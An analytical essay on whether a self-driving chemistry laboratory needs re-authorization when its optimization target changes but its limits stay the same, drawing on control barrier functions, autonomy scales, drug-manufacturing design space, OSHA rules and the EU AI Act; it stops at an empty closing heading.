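# Re-authorizing a self-driving laboratory when only its optimization target changes

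## What a self-driving laboratory is authorized to do, and what a new target changes

A self-driving laboratory is automated experimental equipment coupled to an algorithm that uses past results to choose the next experiment. Scientists use these laboratories to look for better reaction conditions, catalysts, formulations and proteins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the design to Eve, a robotic system for early-stage drug discovery.

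The people who run the laboratory give it a target, which is the quantity or combination of quantities that the algorithm is set to maximize or minimize. Yield is a common target. A series of experiments run toward one target is called a campaign. A laboratory that performs well may receive permission to run unattended within set limits on temperature, reagents and methods. Its owners might then replace yield with another target, such as purity or cost, but keep the same reagents, hardware and limits. Whether the permission still applies depends on what it originally covered.

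### Choose, run, measure, update

King divides the working cycle into seven steps, which reduce to four. The algorithm chooses an experiment, the equipment runs it, instruments measure the outcome, and the software updates its model of how settings relate to results. Then the cycle starts again.

A change of target acts on the choosing. For many reaction-optimization tasks in chemistry the usual method is Bayesian optimization, as Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, point out. It relies on a surrogate model, a statistical model fitted to past runs that predicts the result at an untried setting *x* and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. Write μ(*x*) for the predicted score and σ(*x*) for the uncertainty. One common rule picks the setting with the largest value of

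a(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*),

where κ is a positive number that fixes how much the uncertainty counts. Let κ be 2. If the model predicts a yield of 80% with an uncertainty of 2 points at one setting, and 70% with an uncertainty of 10 points at another, the scores are 84 and 90. The laboratory runs the experiment with the poorer prediction, because the data there are thin and the result might turn out well.

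The target enters this rule through μ and σ. If they are fitted to purity instead of yield, the same algorithm, using the same past runs, ranks the same settings in a different order. The quality of the ranking also depends on the quality of the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, warn that overconfident models can keep selecting actions that look promising but fail in the real experiment, even where the designers have written explicit constraints.

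Many campaigns have several aims at once. Operators can combine them into a single weighted score or look for the Pareto front, the set of results in which no aim can improve without another getting worse. Both methods are now routine. The RoboChem-Flex platform of Pilon, Slattery and colleagues (2026), a low-cost modular laboratory for chemical synthesis, comes with software for multi-objective optimization and for carrying data from one task to another. On such equipment, a new target probably requires only a change of configuration, so the question of permission is easy to overlook.

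A constraint is a condition that every experiment must meet, whatever its score on the target. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) separates safety constraints from feasibility constraints, whose violation has no serious consequences. It also describes a common special case in which the safety function is the objective itself, so the algorithm must keep the objective *f*(*x*) above some threshold *h*. If the operators then replace *f* as the target, they also have to decide whether to keep *f*(*x*) ≥ *h* as a separate constraint. If the laboratory's software never distinguished the target from the constraint, they could remove a safety condition unintentionally. This is an inference from the definitions; the survey does not report such an accident.

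### What the authorization rests on

An authorization is the decision to let a laboratory run at a stated level of human supervision. It is based on written limits, a hazard assessment and a record of past runs.

The approved limits are the ranges of settings, reagents and methods within which the laboratory may act. Zhang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SDL*, a proposed safety framework for these laboratories, borrow a term from self-driving cars and call them the operational design domain. They define it as a set,

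C = {*x* : cᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m},

in which *x* is the state of the whole laboratory (temperatures, pressures, positions, inventories) and each function cᵢ expresses one physical or chemical requirement. The target appears nowhere in this definition. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), which builds on the framework, gives typical entries: the capacity of containers, clearances between moving parts, maximum stirring speeds, and tables of which chemicals are compatible. Software checks a planned step against them in simulation before any hardware moves.

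A hazard assessment identifies what could go wrong within the limits, and checking limits does not always include one. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI agent chose measurements on a real instrument. They describe its checks as operational rather than chemical, because the software controlled which actions reached the instrument but did not assess whether a proposed experiment was dangerous. Zhang and colleagues want checks that also cover chemical hazards. In one case they describe, the planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once, a simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, and the safety software refused the command. The planner then proposed dropwise addition over 30 minutes. This kind of check covers the course of the experiment as well as its settings, but it needs a model accurate enough to predict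 the spike. For new reactions, Zhang and colleagues recommend conservative assumptions until someone has measured the behaviour.

People who assess hazards in advance also have to judge which experiments the laboratory is likely to run. Its operating profile is how often it runs experiments in each part of the space inside its approved limits. Two laboratories with identical limits can have very different profiles, since one may spend months in one small region while the other explores widely. The tested conditions are the part of that space where earlier runs or hazard tests give direct evidence. The approved limits are usually wider than the tested conditions, and the target strongly affects how much of the untested part the laboratory enters.

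### Levels of autonomy and how a laboratory earns them

Zhang and colleagues grade supervision on six levels. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) offers another six-level scale, BASE, for large shared facilities such as X-ray and neutron sources, where visiting scientists may have only 48 to 96 hours on an instrument.

| Level | Scale for self-driving laboratories (Zhang and colleagues' framework) | BASE scale for large facilities |
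|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual: people keep full control and AI advises | Manual: the user does everything |
| 1 | Assisted: a person approves each step | Scripted: the system runs a fixed sequence |
| 2 | Human-on-the-loop: AI executes under continuous monitoring | Reflexive: the system tunes the measurement from simple sensor signals |
| 3 | Bounded autonomy: the system runs within strict limits, with a person on standby | Heuristic: the system seeks out features that the user has defined |
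| 4 | Supervised autonomy: long runs with periodic oversight | Supervisory: the system plans across samples and a person keeps a veto |
| 5 | Full autonomy: a theoretical endpoint | Autonomous: the system forms and tests hypotheses without people |

The most important step for unattended running is from Level 2 to Level 3 on the laboratory scale. Zhang and colleagues allow it only after the laboratory has operated without incident for long enough to support the safety claim statistically, "typically hundreds of successful operations". A safety incident or a violated constraint automatically demotes the laboratory, which can advance again only after its operators have found the root cause and verified the correction.

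Read literally, these rules leave a laboratory at Level 3 when its target changes, because a new target is neither an incident nor a violation and nothing in the promotion rule resets the count. But the rule does not specify which conditions those hundreds of operations must cover. *Safe-SDL* proposes the figure without deriving it from a calculation, and the figure has not yet been tested. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), which would use the framework as its gate before execution, lists systematic hardware and safety validation among its remaining work.

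Le Houx is stricter at the top of the scale, calling Level 5 an unacceptable operational risk for multi-user national facilities because failures at an experimental station are expensive and users bring very different experiments. Level 4 requires a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its use. Before an agent may send commands to the instrument, its control policy must pass a test in a simulated copy of the beamline.

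His mathematics also includes something close to changing the target while keeping the limits fixed. The agent maximizes information gained per unit of cost, and the user sets the weights on four costs: time, radiation dose, data storage and computation. Weights of 0.1 on time and 10 on dose produce a gentle mode for fragile samples, while a weight of 10 on time alone produces a fast mode. Both modes have the same safety constraint. Because the weights help determine the control policy, one could argue that changing them calls for a new simulation test, though the scheme does not state this as a rule.

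A level number means little unless its scale is named. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) uses five levels modelled on those for cars and places A-Lab, an automated laboratory for inorganic materials, at level IV. Le Houx cites the same laboratory as a demonstration of Level 5, which Zhang and colleagues consider out of reach at present. The scales also differ in how they treat the target. At the third level of King's scale, people specify "the objective, available actions and operational boundaries", whereas Level 3 of Zhang and colleagues' scale mentions only the boundaries.

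### An invented example

The following laboratory is invented, and so are all its numbers. It makes a product P by feeding reagent B slowly into a vessel that contains reagent A in a solvent. B can also attack P and turn it into a worthless by-product. The algorithm may vary four settings:

- temperature, from 0 to 60 °C
- starting concentration of A, from 0.5 to 3.0 mol/L
- feed time for B, from 10 to 120 minutes
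- amount of B, from 1.0 to 1.5 equivalents (moles of B per mole of A)

The laboratory qualified for its current autonomy while maximizing yield, the share of the original A that ends up as P. Its runs clustered near 45 °C and 1.0 mol/L. It is now at Level 3 on the scale of Zhang and colleagues.

The chemists then set a new target, selectivity plus low solvent cost. Selectivity is the share of the *consumed* A that becomes P, so unreacted A does not lower it. A run that turns 90% of the A into P and 8% into by-product, leaving 2% unreacted, has a yield of 90% and a selectivity of about 92%. A run that stops early, with 60% as P, 2% as by-product and 38% unreacted, has a yield of only 60% but a selectivity of about 97%. An algorithm optimizing for selectivity may therefore stop runs early, which one optimizing for yield would avoid. Stopping early leaves A and B together in the vessel with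 heat still to release.

Solvent cost has a pull of its own. At 1.0 mol/L each mole of A needs about a litre of solution, and at 3.0 mol/L about a third of a litre. If S(*x*) is the selectivity, K(*x*) the cost of solvent per mole of P, and λ a number by which the chemists trade one against the other, the laboratory has gone from maximizing yield to maximizing

J(*x*) = S(*x*) − λK(*x*)

over exactly the same ranges. Four ranges make a four-dimensional box with sixteen corners, and every corner is within the approved limits. One of them combines 3.0 mol/L with a 10-minute feed at 0 °C. Nobody has forbidden that experiment, and a laboratory that worked near 45 °C and 1.0 mol/L has little or no experience of it.

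### What the literature offers, and three possible answers

There is no known study in which researchers changed only the target of a self-driving laboratory and asked whether its authorization still held. There is also no known safety rule written for such laboratories that covers this case. General rules on managing change in chemical workplaces, such as those of the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, may still apply.

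Among the experiments, the work of Möller and colleagues comes closest to the question of re-authorization after a change of target. Their software lets an AI agent revise a campaign midway while keeping the record of earlier results. In a five-day campaign with several objectives on RoboChem-Flex, it raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments. The robot-side safeguards they describe check the proposed conditions against the platform's current capabilities and require a technician to certify the vial layout, and they would apply equally to any target. Möller and colleagues study how to keep optimization going, which is a separate matter from renewing an authorization.

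*Autonomous Discovery of Tough Structures* (2023) covers a much longer record of 25,387 experiments on the BEAR, a platform that prints structures and tests them. The researchers pursued different goals over several years, but they also introduced new materials, changed the limits and used 23 rules for choosing experiments, so nobody could separate the effect of a new goal from the effects of the other changes. In *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), Leong, Griesbach and colleagues link the need for safeguards to the growing range of chemical processes these laboratories perform, which is a change of chemistry, not of target.

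Two documents do treat the objective as something that people approve. In Liu and colleagues' system, a researcher approves the objective, metric, instrument method and budget once per campaign. Outside the field, NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014) lists a change "in study objectives" among the changes that an animal-care committee must approve, along with a change of species. That rule protects research animals, so it is only an analogy for a chemical laboratory.

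There are therefore three possible answers, and the arguments for them have to come largely from neighbouring fields and from how the laboratory works. The permissive answer is that the authorization covered every setting inside the limits, so a new target that requires no settings outside them needs no new decision. The strict answer is that the approvers judged a laboratory with a particular purpose, so a new target requires a new authorization. A middle answer is that the approvers should agree in advance which changes of target are acceptable, and do a limited review of the experiments that each new target makes more likely.

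## The case for no new authorization while the limits stay the same

The argument for requiring no new authorization is that if every experiment inside the approved limits is safe, and the laboratory cannot run an experiment outside them, then the laboratory is safe whatever its target. A new target changes which of the permitted experiments the laboratory runs, but does not permit any new ones.

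### Why the target drops out

The set that Zhang and colleagues use for the approved limits in *Safe-SDL*, C = {*x* : cᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0}, makes it possible to state this exactly. Since *x* is the state of the laboratory at one moment, an experiment is a path through many states. Let *s* be the settings that the algorithm chooses for one run, and let A be the collection of settings for which the state stays inside C from the start of the run to the end. The argument then has four steps:

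1. Every state in C is safe.
2. Every experiment in A is therefore safe, because its path never leaves C.
3. The laboratory runs only experiments in A.
4. For any target J, the best permitted experiment is the *s* in A with the highest J(*s*). That experiment is safe, and so is every experiment the laboratory runs while searching for it.

J appears only in the last step, which holds for any J, including yield, selectivity, cost or even a perverse target such as the highest possible temperature. With that target, the laboratory would find the hottest experiment in A, which is still safe by the second step.

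No assessor can promise perfect safety, but the argument also works with probabilities. Suppose the assessors have shown that the chance of a harmful accident, p(*s*), is at most ε for every experiment in A. Let q(*s*) be the share of runs that the laboratory makes at settings *s*, which is its operating profile. The average risk per run is

Σ q(*s*) p(*s*) ≤ ε,

because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If ε is one in 100,000, a campaign of 500 runs has at most a 0.5% chance of an accident, wherever the runs fall. A new target may still raise the actual risk, for example from one in ten million per run to one in 100,000. The permissive reply is that the approvers already accepted the higher figure when they accepted the limits.

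Consistency is another argument against requiring new authorization. Even with a fixed target, nobody knows in advance which experiments a self-driving laboratory will choose. Operators can also send it into unfamiliar settings without changing the target, by raising κ, the weight that the selection rule gives to uncertainty. If the approvers let the algorithm choose freely within the limits, they presumably accepted every experiment it could choose there, and it is hard to see why the reason for a choice should matter.

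### How software holds the laboratory inside its limits

The third step of the argument needs some means of enforcement. Zhang and colleagues propose control barrier functions, which come from control theory. A barrier function h(*x*) is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative outside it. The controller requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number. Far from the boundary h is large, so the laboratory may approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted speed shrinks with it. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero and h may not fall any further, so a laboratory that starts in a safe state remains in one.

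To apply the rule, the software reads the current state from the sensors and uses a model of the equipment to predict how fast h would change under the AI's command, *u*_AI. If the condition holds, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the software picks the command *u* that satisfies the condition and minimizes ‖*u* − *u*_AI‖², the squared distance from the AI's command. When there are several limits, the corrected command must satisfy all of them.

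In an invented example of the correction, a vessel's temperature T must not exceed 60 °C, so h = 60 − T. Cooling lowers the temperature by 1 °C per minute, and each mL/min of feed raises it by 3 °C per minute, so dT/dt = 3*u* − 1, where *u* is the feed rate. With γ = 0.2 per minute, the condition becomes 3*u* − 1 ≤ 0.2(60 − T). The AI's proposed feed rate is 2 mL/min throughout.

| Temperature (°C) | Highest permitted feed (mL/min) | Feed after correction (mL/min) |
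|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 58 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At 60 °C the permitted feed produces exactly as much heat as the cooling removes. The calculation uses the temperature, the limit and the command, so it would give the same answers whether the AI commanded a fast feed to improve yield or to reduce cost.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend separating this layer from the one that pursues the target. Their barrier functions run on dedicated hardware with verified firmware, independently of the planning software. Operators who change the target would edit only the planning software and leave the safety layer unchanged. This separation is probably the best engineering reason for not requiring a new authorization.

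The guarantee requires that every safe state have an available command that keeps the laboratory safe, so the controls need enough influence over the dangerous quantity. In the example, slowing the feed cools the vessel at once. If unreacted reagent had built up, it would keep releasing heat after the feed stopped, and the simple equation for temperature would be wrong.

The mathematics also assumes continuous observation and control, but laboratory software usually sends separate instructions and waits for each to finish. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a procedure modelled on database transactions. Before the hardware moves, the software records the request, locks the equipment it needs, simulates the whole path to the requested state and checks that path against the limits. It aborts the step if the readings differ significantly from the prediction, and finally confirms that the equipment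 reached the intended state.

Designers can also build the limits into the choice of experiment, so that the algorithm never proposes a forbidden one. This is Bayesian optimization with known constraints, which Hickman and colleagues (2022) developed for chemistry in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*. In its basic form the algorithm picks the highest-scoring setting within A:

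next *s* = the *s* in A with the largest a(*s*),

where a(*s*) is the score that combines the predicted result with its uncertainty. "Known" means that the software can check a setting against the constraint before the run. Algorithms that have to learn an unknown constraint from their own results face a harder problem.

A known constraint can tie several settings together. The chemists might decide that the invented laboratory should never add B faster than 0.05 moles per litre per minute. If *c* is the concentration of A, *e* the equivalents of B and *t* the feed time in minutes, they would require *ce*/*t* ≤ 0.05. With one equivalent of B, a run at 1.0 mol/L needs a feed of at least 20 minutes, and a run at 3.0 mol/L needs at least 60. This would exclude the 10-minute feed at 3.0 mol/L that the original ranges allowed. Changing the target from yield to selectivity and solvent cost would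 change a(*s*) but not the inequality.

### The design space in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers already work under a rule much like the permissive answer. Regulators and industry write common technical guidelines for medicines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017, with text from 2009) defines a design space as a combination of material properties and process settings "demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". The manufacturer proposes the design space, and the regulator assesses and approves it. After approval, "Working within the design space is not considered as a change." Moving out of it is a change and would normally start a regulatory approval process.

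The guideline also mentions that manufacturers might be able to improve a process within its approved design space without further regulatory review. A manufacturer that had chosen its settings for speed could presumably then switch to cheaper ones, which is close to changing the target within fixed limits.

However, the quality criteria would still apply as constraints. In one of the guideline's examples, the design space is the overlap of two regions, one where tablets dissolve well enough and one where they do not crumble too much. A third criterion could make the overlap smaller. An approved design space therefore supports free movement only with respect to the criteria the manufacturer tested.

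The guideline is a precedent for laboratory safety only by analogy, and the analogy is limited because the guideline concerns the quality of medicines. A manufacturer can discard a bad batch before it reaches a patient, but a laboratory cannot undo an explosion.

Under the guideline, "a combination of proven acceptable ranges does not constitute a design space," a qualification that matters more for self-driving laboratories. A proven acceptable range is a range for one setting that gives good results while the other settings stay constant. The reason, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers (R5)* (2026), is that experiments that vary one setting at a time may miss interactions between settings. Manufacturers may still use proven acceptable ranges.

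In a worked example from the European Medicines Agency guideline, two settings of a granulation step affect how well a tablet dissolves, and more than 80% must dissolve. The settings interact, so the acceptable range of each depends on the value of the other. When the first setting is 46, the second may lie between 0 and 1.5. When the second is 0.8, the first may lie between 43 and 54. For simplicity, the manufacturer may choose a smaller rectangle, from 44 to 53 on the first setting and from 0 to 1.1 on the second, in which every combination passes. A design space can therefore use simple ranges, provided that the evidence covers their combinations.

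A new target needs no new authorization if the chemists have shown that every combination of settings within the limits is safe. Suppose the chemists in the invented laboratory had instead tested ten values of each of their four settings, keeping the other three at their usual values. That takes 37 different experiments, because the four series share one, but the same values form 10,000 combinations. While the laboratory optimized yield, it stayed near the usual values, where the four series cross, so the untested combinations made little difference. A new target could send it to combinations that none of the 37 experiments covered.

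Past production data does not necessarily fill the gap either. According to the FDA document, data from a process that has run within narrow ranges may not be enough to establish a wider design space, so the manufacturer may need additional studies. The European Medicines Agency guideline similarly bases regulatory decisions on the level of knowledge gained rather than the volume of data. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues suggest hundreds of successful operations as the criterion for promotion to Level 3.

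### What US workplace rules require

The US federal rule with the most detailed procedure for changes to a chemical process is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Paragraph (l) requires employers to manage changes through written procedures. The requirement applies when they alter the chemicals, equipment, technology or procedures of a process, or modify a facility in a way that affects a process under the rule. Before a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorize it.

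A "replacement in kind", defined as one "which satisfies the design specification", is exempt. A new pump that meets the old one's specification clearly qualifies. Whether a new target could qualify would depend on how the owners wrote the laboratory's specification. If it listed only ranges, reagents and equipment, they could argue that the laboratory still satisfied it, but that argument would fail if it described a laboratory for maximizing yield. The definition fits physical parts more naturally than goals, so the owners would be unwise to rely on this exemption alone.

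An appendix of guidance supports both sides. It allows operators flexibility to maintain safe operation within the established parameters and calls for review when they go outside them, which favours not requiring a new authorization. But it lists "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality" as changes in process technology, and revisions to computer programs as equipment changes. A new target leads to new operating conditions and may also involve a program revision.

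These passages can be reconciled if the employer reviews the operating window once and operators then move freely within it. A self-driving laboratory changes its conditions in nearly every run to improve the result, and a separate review each time would make unattended operation impossible. This reading is plausible, but the original review may not have considered the whole window. The guidance also covers temporary changes, so a campaign's short length would not exempt it. For minor changes that the employer understands well, the guidance allows a checklist reviewed by an authorized person.

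Most research laboratories fall outside the process safety rule anyway. The rule covers processes that involve listed chemicals at or above set threshold quantities, or 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) or more of certain flammable materials. OSHA (1992) confirmed in a letter that a laboratory as defined in 29 CFR 1910.1450 is not subject to the rule, because its quantities are below the thresholds.

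The other regulation, the laboratory standard, normally covers research laboratories. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), it applies when staff handle hazardous chemicals in containers that one person can manage safely, use several chemicals or procedures, and have protective equipment and practices in place. The work must not be part of a production process or simulate one. OSHA's online text, *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, has the same definitions and shows no amendment after 2012.

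The laboratory standard has no equivalent of the procedure in paragraph (l). It requires a written Chemical Hygiene Plan, which must state when an operation, procedure or activity needs prior approval. The employer could list "any new optimization target" among those circumstances. If the plan does not list it and no other listed circumstance applies, this requirement does not by itself make a new approval necessary. A policy of no new authorization can therefore be lawful, but the requirement does not show that the policy is safe, because the employer decides what to list.

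A change of target might occasionally matter because the laboratory standard excludes work that simulates production. If a laboratory switches its target from yield to manufacturing cost and starts to imitate a planned production line, an inspector could argue that this is no longer laboratory use as the standard defines it. The employer would then have to follow OSHA's separate health standards for the substances involved. Whether the process safety rule applies would still depend on the quantities.

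### What the argument needs

When the limits stay the same, changing the optimization target requires no new authorization if three conditions hold. These concern how combinations are assessed, which hazards are listed and how the laboratory's state is measured.

Someone must have assessed every permitted combination of settings, but this does not require running them all. The FDA document lets drug manufacturers choose which interactions to study if they justify the choice with a risk assessment, and manufacturers are not expected to run final validation batches at the outer limits of the design space. A chemical laboratory could use similar reasoning. If its vessel and ventilation can contain the heat and gas from the largest permitted charge reacting all at once, one worst-case calculation covers many combinations. The case for no new authorization is therefore most convincing for small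 volumes and mild chemistry. Zhang and colleagues do not rely on the limits alone, since at intermediate levels of autonomy they also want the laboratory to call a person when it approaches a limit or encounters a novel situation.

The list of constraints must also cover every serious hazard. C contains only the requirements that someone wrote down as functions c₁ to cₘ. If a hazard is missing, the software can enforce every constraint and still let the laboratory enter a dangerous state. In the invented laboratory, runs that stop early under the new target send unreacted A and B to the waste bottle, where they can go on reacting. The limits on the reaction vessel don't cover the waste bottle, and there may have been no need to consider it under the old target.

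Compliance with the laboratory standard does not guarantee a complete list. The standard's definition of a hazardous chemical covers health hazards and simple asphyxiants, while explosive, flammable and self-reactive chemicals fall under a separate definition of physical hazards. After an explosion at Texas Tech University, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended telling research laboratories that they also need programs to control physical hazards (*Texas Tech University Chemistry Lab Explosion*). OSHA responded by giving physical hazards more emphasis in an appendix to the standard, according to a later CSB document, but the appendix is not mandatory. An employer's Chemical Hygiene Plan could therefore cover toxic exposure thoroughly and barely address runaway reactions.

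Finally, the laboratory must measure the state its constraints refer to. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, distinguishes between the conditions that the software commands, those that actually occur and those that the instruments observe. A limit on the commanded temperature gives no protection if the heater overshoots, and a limit on the observed temperature fails if the sensor has drifted or sits in the wrong place. The review also points out that missing data can depend on how an experiment went, so the record may be thinnest for the runs that went badly. In the invented laboratory, the important quantity is the amount of unreacted B in the vessel. A thermometer cannot measure it directly, and the temperature may look normal until that B starts to react.

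## The case that the target is part of what was authorized

In practice, approvers see a plan for using the equipment, which names both a result to look for and the ranges to stay within. On the strict view, they approve the whole plan, so a laboratory with a new target is carrying out a different plan. The argument that no new authorization is needed assumes that they decided only on the ranges.

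Let A again be the collection of settings that keep the laboratory within its limits, and J the target. Either of these sentences could describe the permission:

- The laboratory may run any experiment in A.
- The laboratory may run experiments in A in order to maximize J.

Under the first wording, the permission still holds when the target changes, but the second makes J part of the permission, so an operator who replaces J is no longer authorized. An approval document may not make clear which meaning applies, so anyone defending the strict position has to explain why the second is the better default.

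### What the approvers relied on

The permissive argument depends on a finding that every experiment in A is safe, but the approvers of the hypothetical laboratory had only a cluster of successful runs that the algorithm had chosen to maximize yield. From these they could reasonably conclude that the laboratory was safe while it pursued yield. No matter how much of that record carries over statistically to another target, the approvers never concluded that all of A was safe, and operators cannot make that judgment for them by editing a configuration file.

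Approvers also weigh risk against what the work is for. They might accept a 0.5% chance of an accident over 500 runs to find a better way to make a scarce medicine, but refuse the same chance if the only gain were a cheaper solvent. The permissive reply is that they accepted the higher risk when they accepted the limits, but this holds only if the purpose played no part in their decision.

A target can also make the results dangerous while every experiment stays safe. The permissive argument is harder to defend for a target such as toxicity than for one such as the highest possible temperature. The vessel could stay cool and well ventilated throughout a campaign that gave the operators a recipe for a poison. Urbina and colleagues (2022) reversed the toxicity term in the target of a drug-design program, which then proposed toxic molecules, though this work was purely computational. Designers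 could constrain what the laboratory may make, but only if they had thought of such a target beforehand.

Finally, the people who supervise a laboratory often use its score to detect faults. Suppose the line that feeds B into the invented laboratory's vessel is partly blocked. If the target is yield, the score falls because less of the A turns into P, and someone investigates. If the target is selectivity, the same fault may raise the score, because with less B in the vessel, less of the P turns into by-product. The score for solvent cost would get worse, but whether anyone noticed would depend on how heavily the chemists had weighted it. An approver who agreed to periodic oversight may have counted on the old score to reveal such faults.

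### An approved objective on a working instrument

Liu and colleagues built their system so that a person approves the target. They looked for the oxidant and amount that best convert p-toluidine into an azo compound, a type of molecule common in dyes. People designed and prepared a plate of 28 wells, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each and four controls. After the reactions finished, an AI agent chose which wells to measure by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a sample into its components and identifies them by mass.

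Before the campaign, the agent drafted its limits from the researcher's instructions, and the researcher approved them once, on a card in the software. The limits covered the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent could use. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act, after which the agent needed no approval for individual measurements. The longest period without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

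It made sense to include the objective in the authorization because changing it could change which oxidant the agent recommended. Hypochlorite-based oxidants consumed nearly all the starting material but made far less of the azo compound than potassium permanganate did. An agent told to maximize consumption of the starting material could have used the same wells, method and budget and recommended a worse oxidant. A researcher who had approved only the wells, method and budget would not have known which objective the agent would pursue.

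The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests.

| Reason for refusal or deferral | Requests | What the software prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not enabled the agent to act | 1 | An injection without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Another session had the instrument | 2 | Competing submissions |
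| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | A loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending budget twice on one well |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | More than 20 queued runs |

Before each injection, the software confirms that the campaign is active, the well is allowed and not already in progress, some budget remains, and the method is the approved one. None of these checks depends on the objective, so an agent pursuing a different one would pass them all. A person's approval is therefore the main protection against an unwanted target in this design. A defender of the permissive position could answer that the software is right to ignore the objective, and that people approve objectives for scientific reasons, not for safety.

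That answer is somewhat persuasive here because the experiments carried little risk. Each reaction had a volume of 0.2 mL and was over before the agent took control. The checks do not cover chemical hazards, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent that could assess those hazards before a person approves the campaign limits. The approver would then see the objective and the hazards together, as the strict position requires.

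About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

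The researcher's request arguably changed the aim as well as the number. The original objective was to find the best well on a finite budget, and the new instruction was to cover the whole plate. The agent could still choose the order and the repeats, but it could no longer skip a well. In a later test on archived data, the agent typically found the best well at about its seventh injection when the budget was tight. In the only run with a budget of 28, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well at its 21st injection. That single run tentatively suggests that changing one approved item can alter how an agent pursues the others.

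A laboratory that adopts the strict position therefore needs a quick way to submit an amendment. Without one, its staff will be tempted to edit the record, and the approval will no longer describe the campaign they are running.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes purpose part of what assessors approve. High-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that they meet the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the "intended purpose for which the AI system has been assessed". According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the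 Act's explanatory preamble, a system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system and undergo a new assessment.

An unforeseen change of purpose is therefore enough to require a new assessment, even if the provider shows that the system still meets every technical requirement. For a laboratory, the equivalent would be showing that it is still within its limits.

It is less clear whether a new optimization target would be a new intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A switch from yield to cost would fit the stated purpose if the documentation described the laboratory's software as a tool for optimizing reactions toward any objective the user chooses, but not if it described a tool for finding the highest-yielding conditions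 for P. The Act uses a separate word, "objectives", in its definition of an AI system, so a lawyer could not simply equate a system's objectives with its intended purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives a hiring example that is close to the laboratory's situation. The series it belongs to received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A retailer uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it for internal promotions, with new kinds of data and a feature that analyzes videos, this is likely to be a substantial modification. In a variant, the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. This changes no code or training data but may change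 the system's risks. CERRE calls this variant ambiguous and asks for official guidance. As of June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

The Act is only an analogy for most self-driving laboratories because Article 2(6), as CERRE summarizes it, exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left this exemption and the definitions of intended purpose and substantial modification unchanged.

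The exemption does not cover every AI system that researchers may use. The others remain subject to the Act, according to its preamble (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A European laboratory that bought a general-purpose AI assistant and let it choose experiments could not assume that the exemption applied. A company that used one system for both research and running production would also struggle to claim that research was the system's sole purpose.

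Even outside the exemption, the rules on substantial modification apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use can be on a list that includes employment, education and law enforcement but not laboratory chemistry, or it can be a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws. Under the July amendment, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

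Under this exception, a system with an economic aim can still be a safety matter. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes an example from the Commission's draft of May 2026, a program that optimizes combustion efficiency in a household gas appliance. The program counts as a safety component even if the manufacturer describes its purpose as efficiency, because a failure could cause a fire or explosion or release carbon monoxide. The example only partly supports the strict position, since the classification depends on what could go wrong and not on the stated aim. According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules will not start to apply until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

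### Does every small edit need approval?

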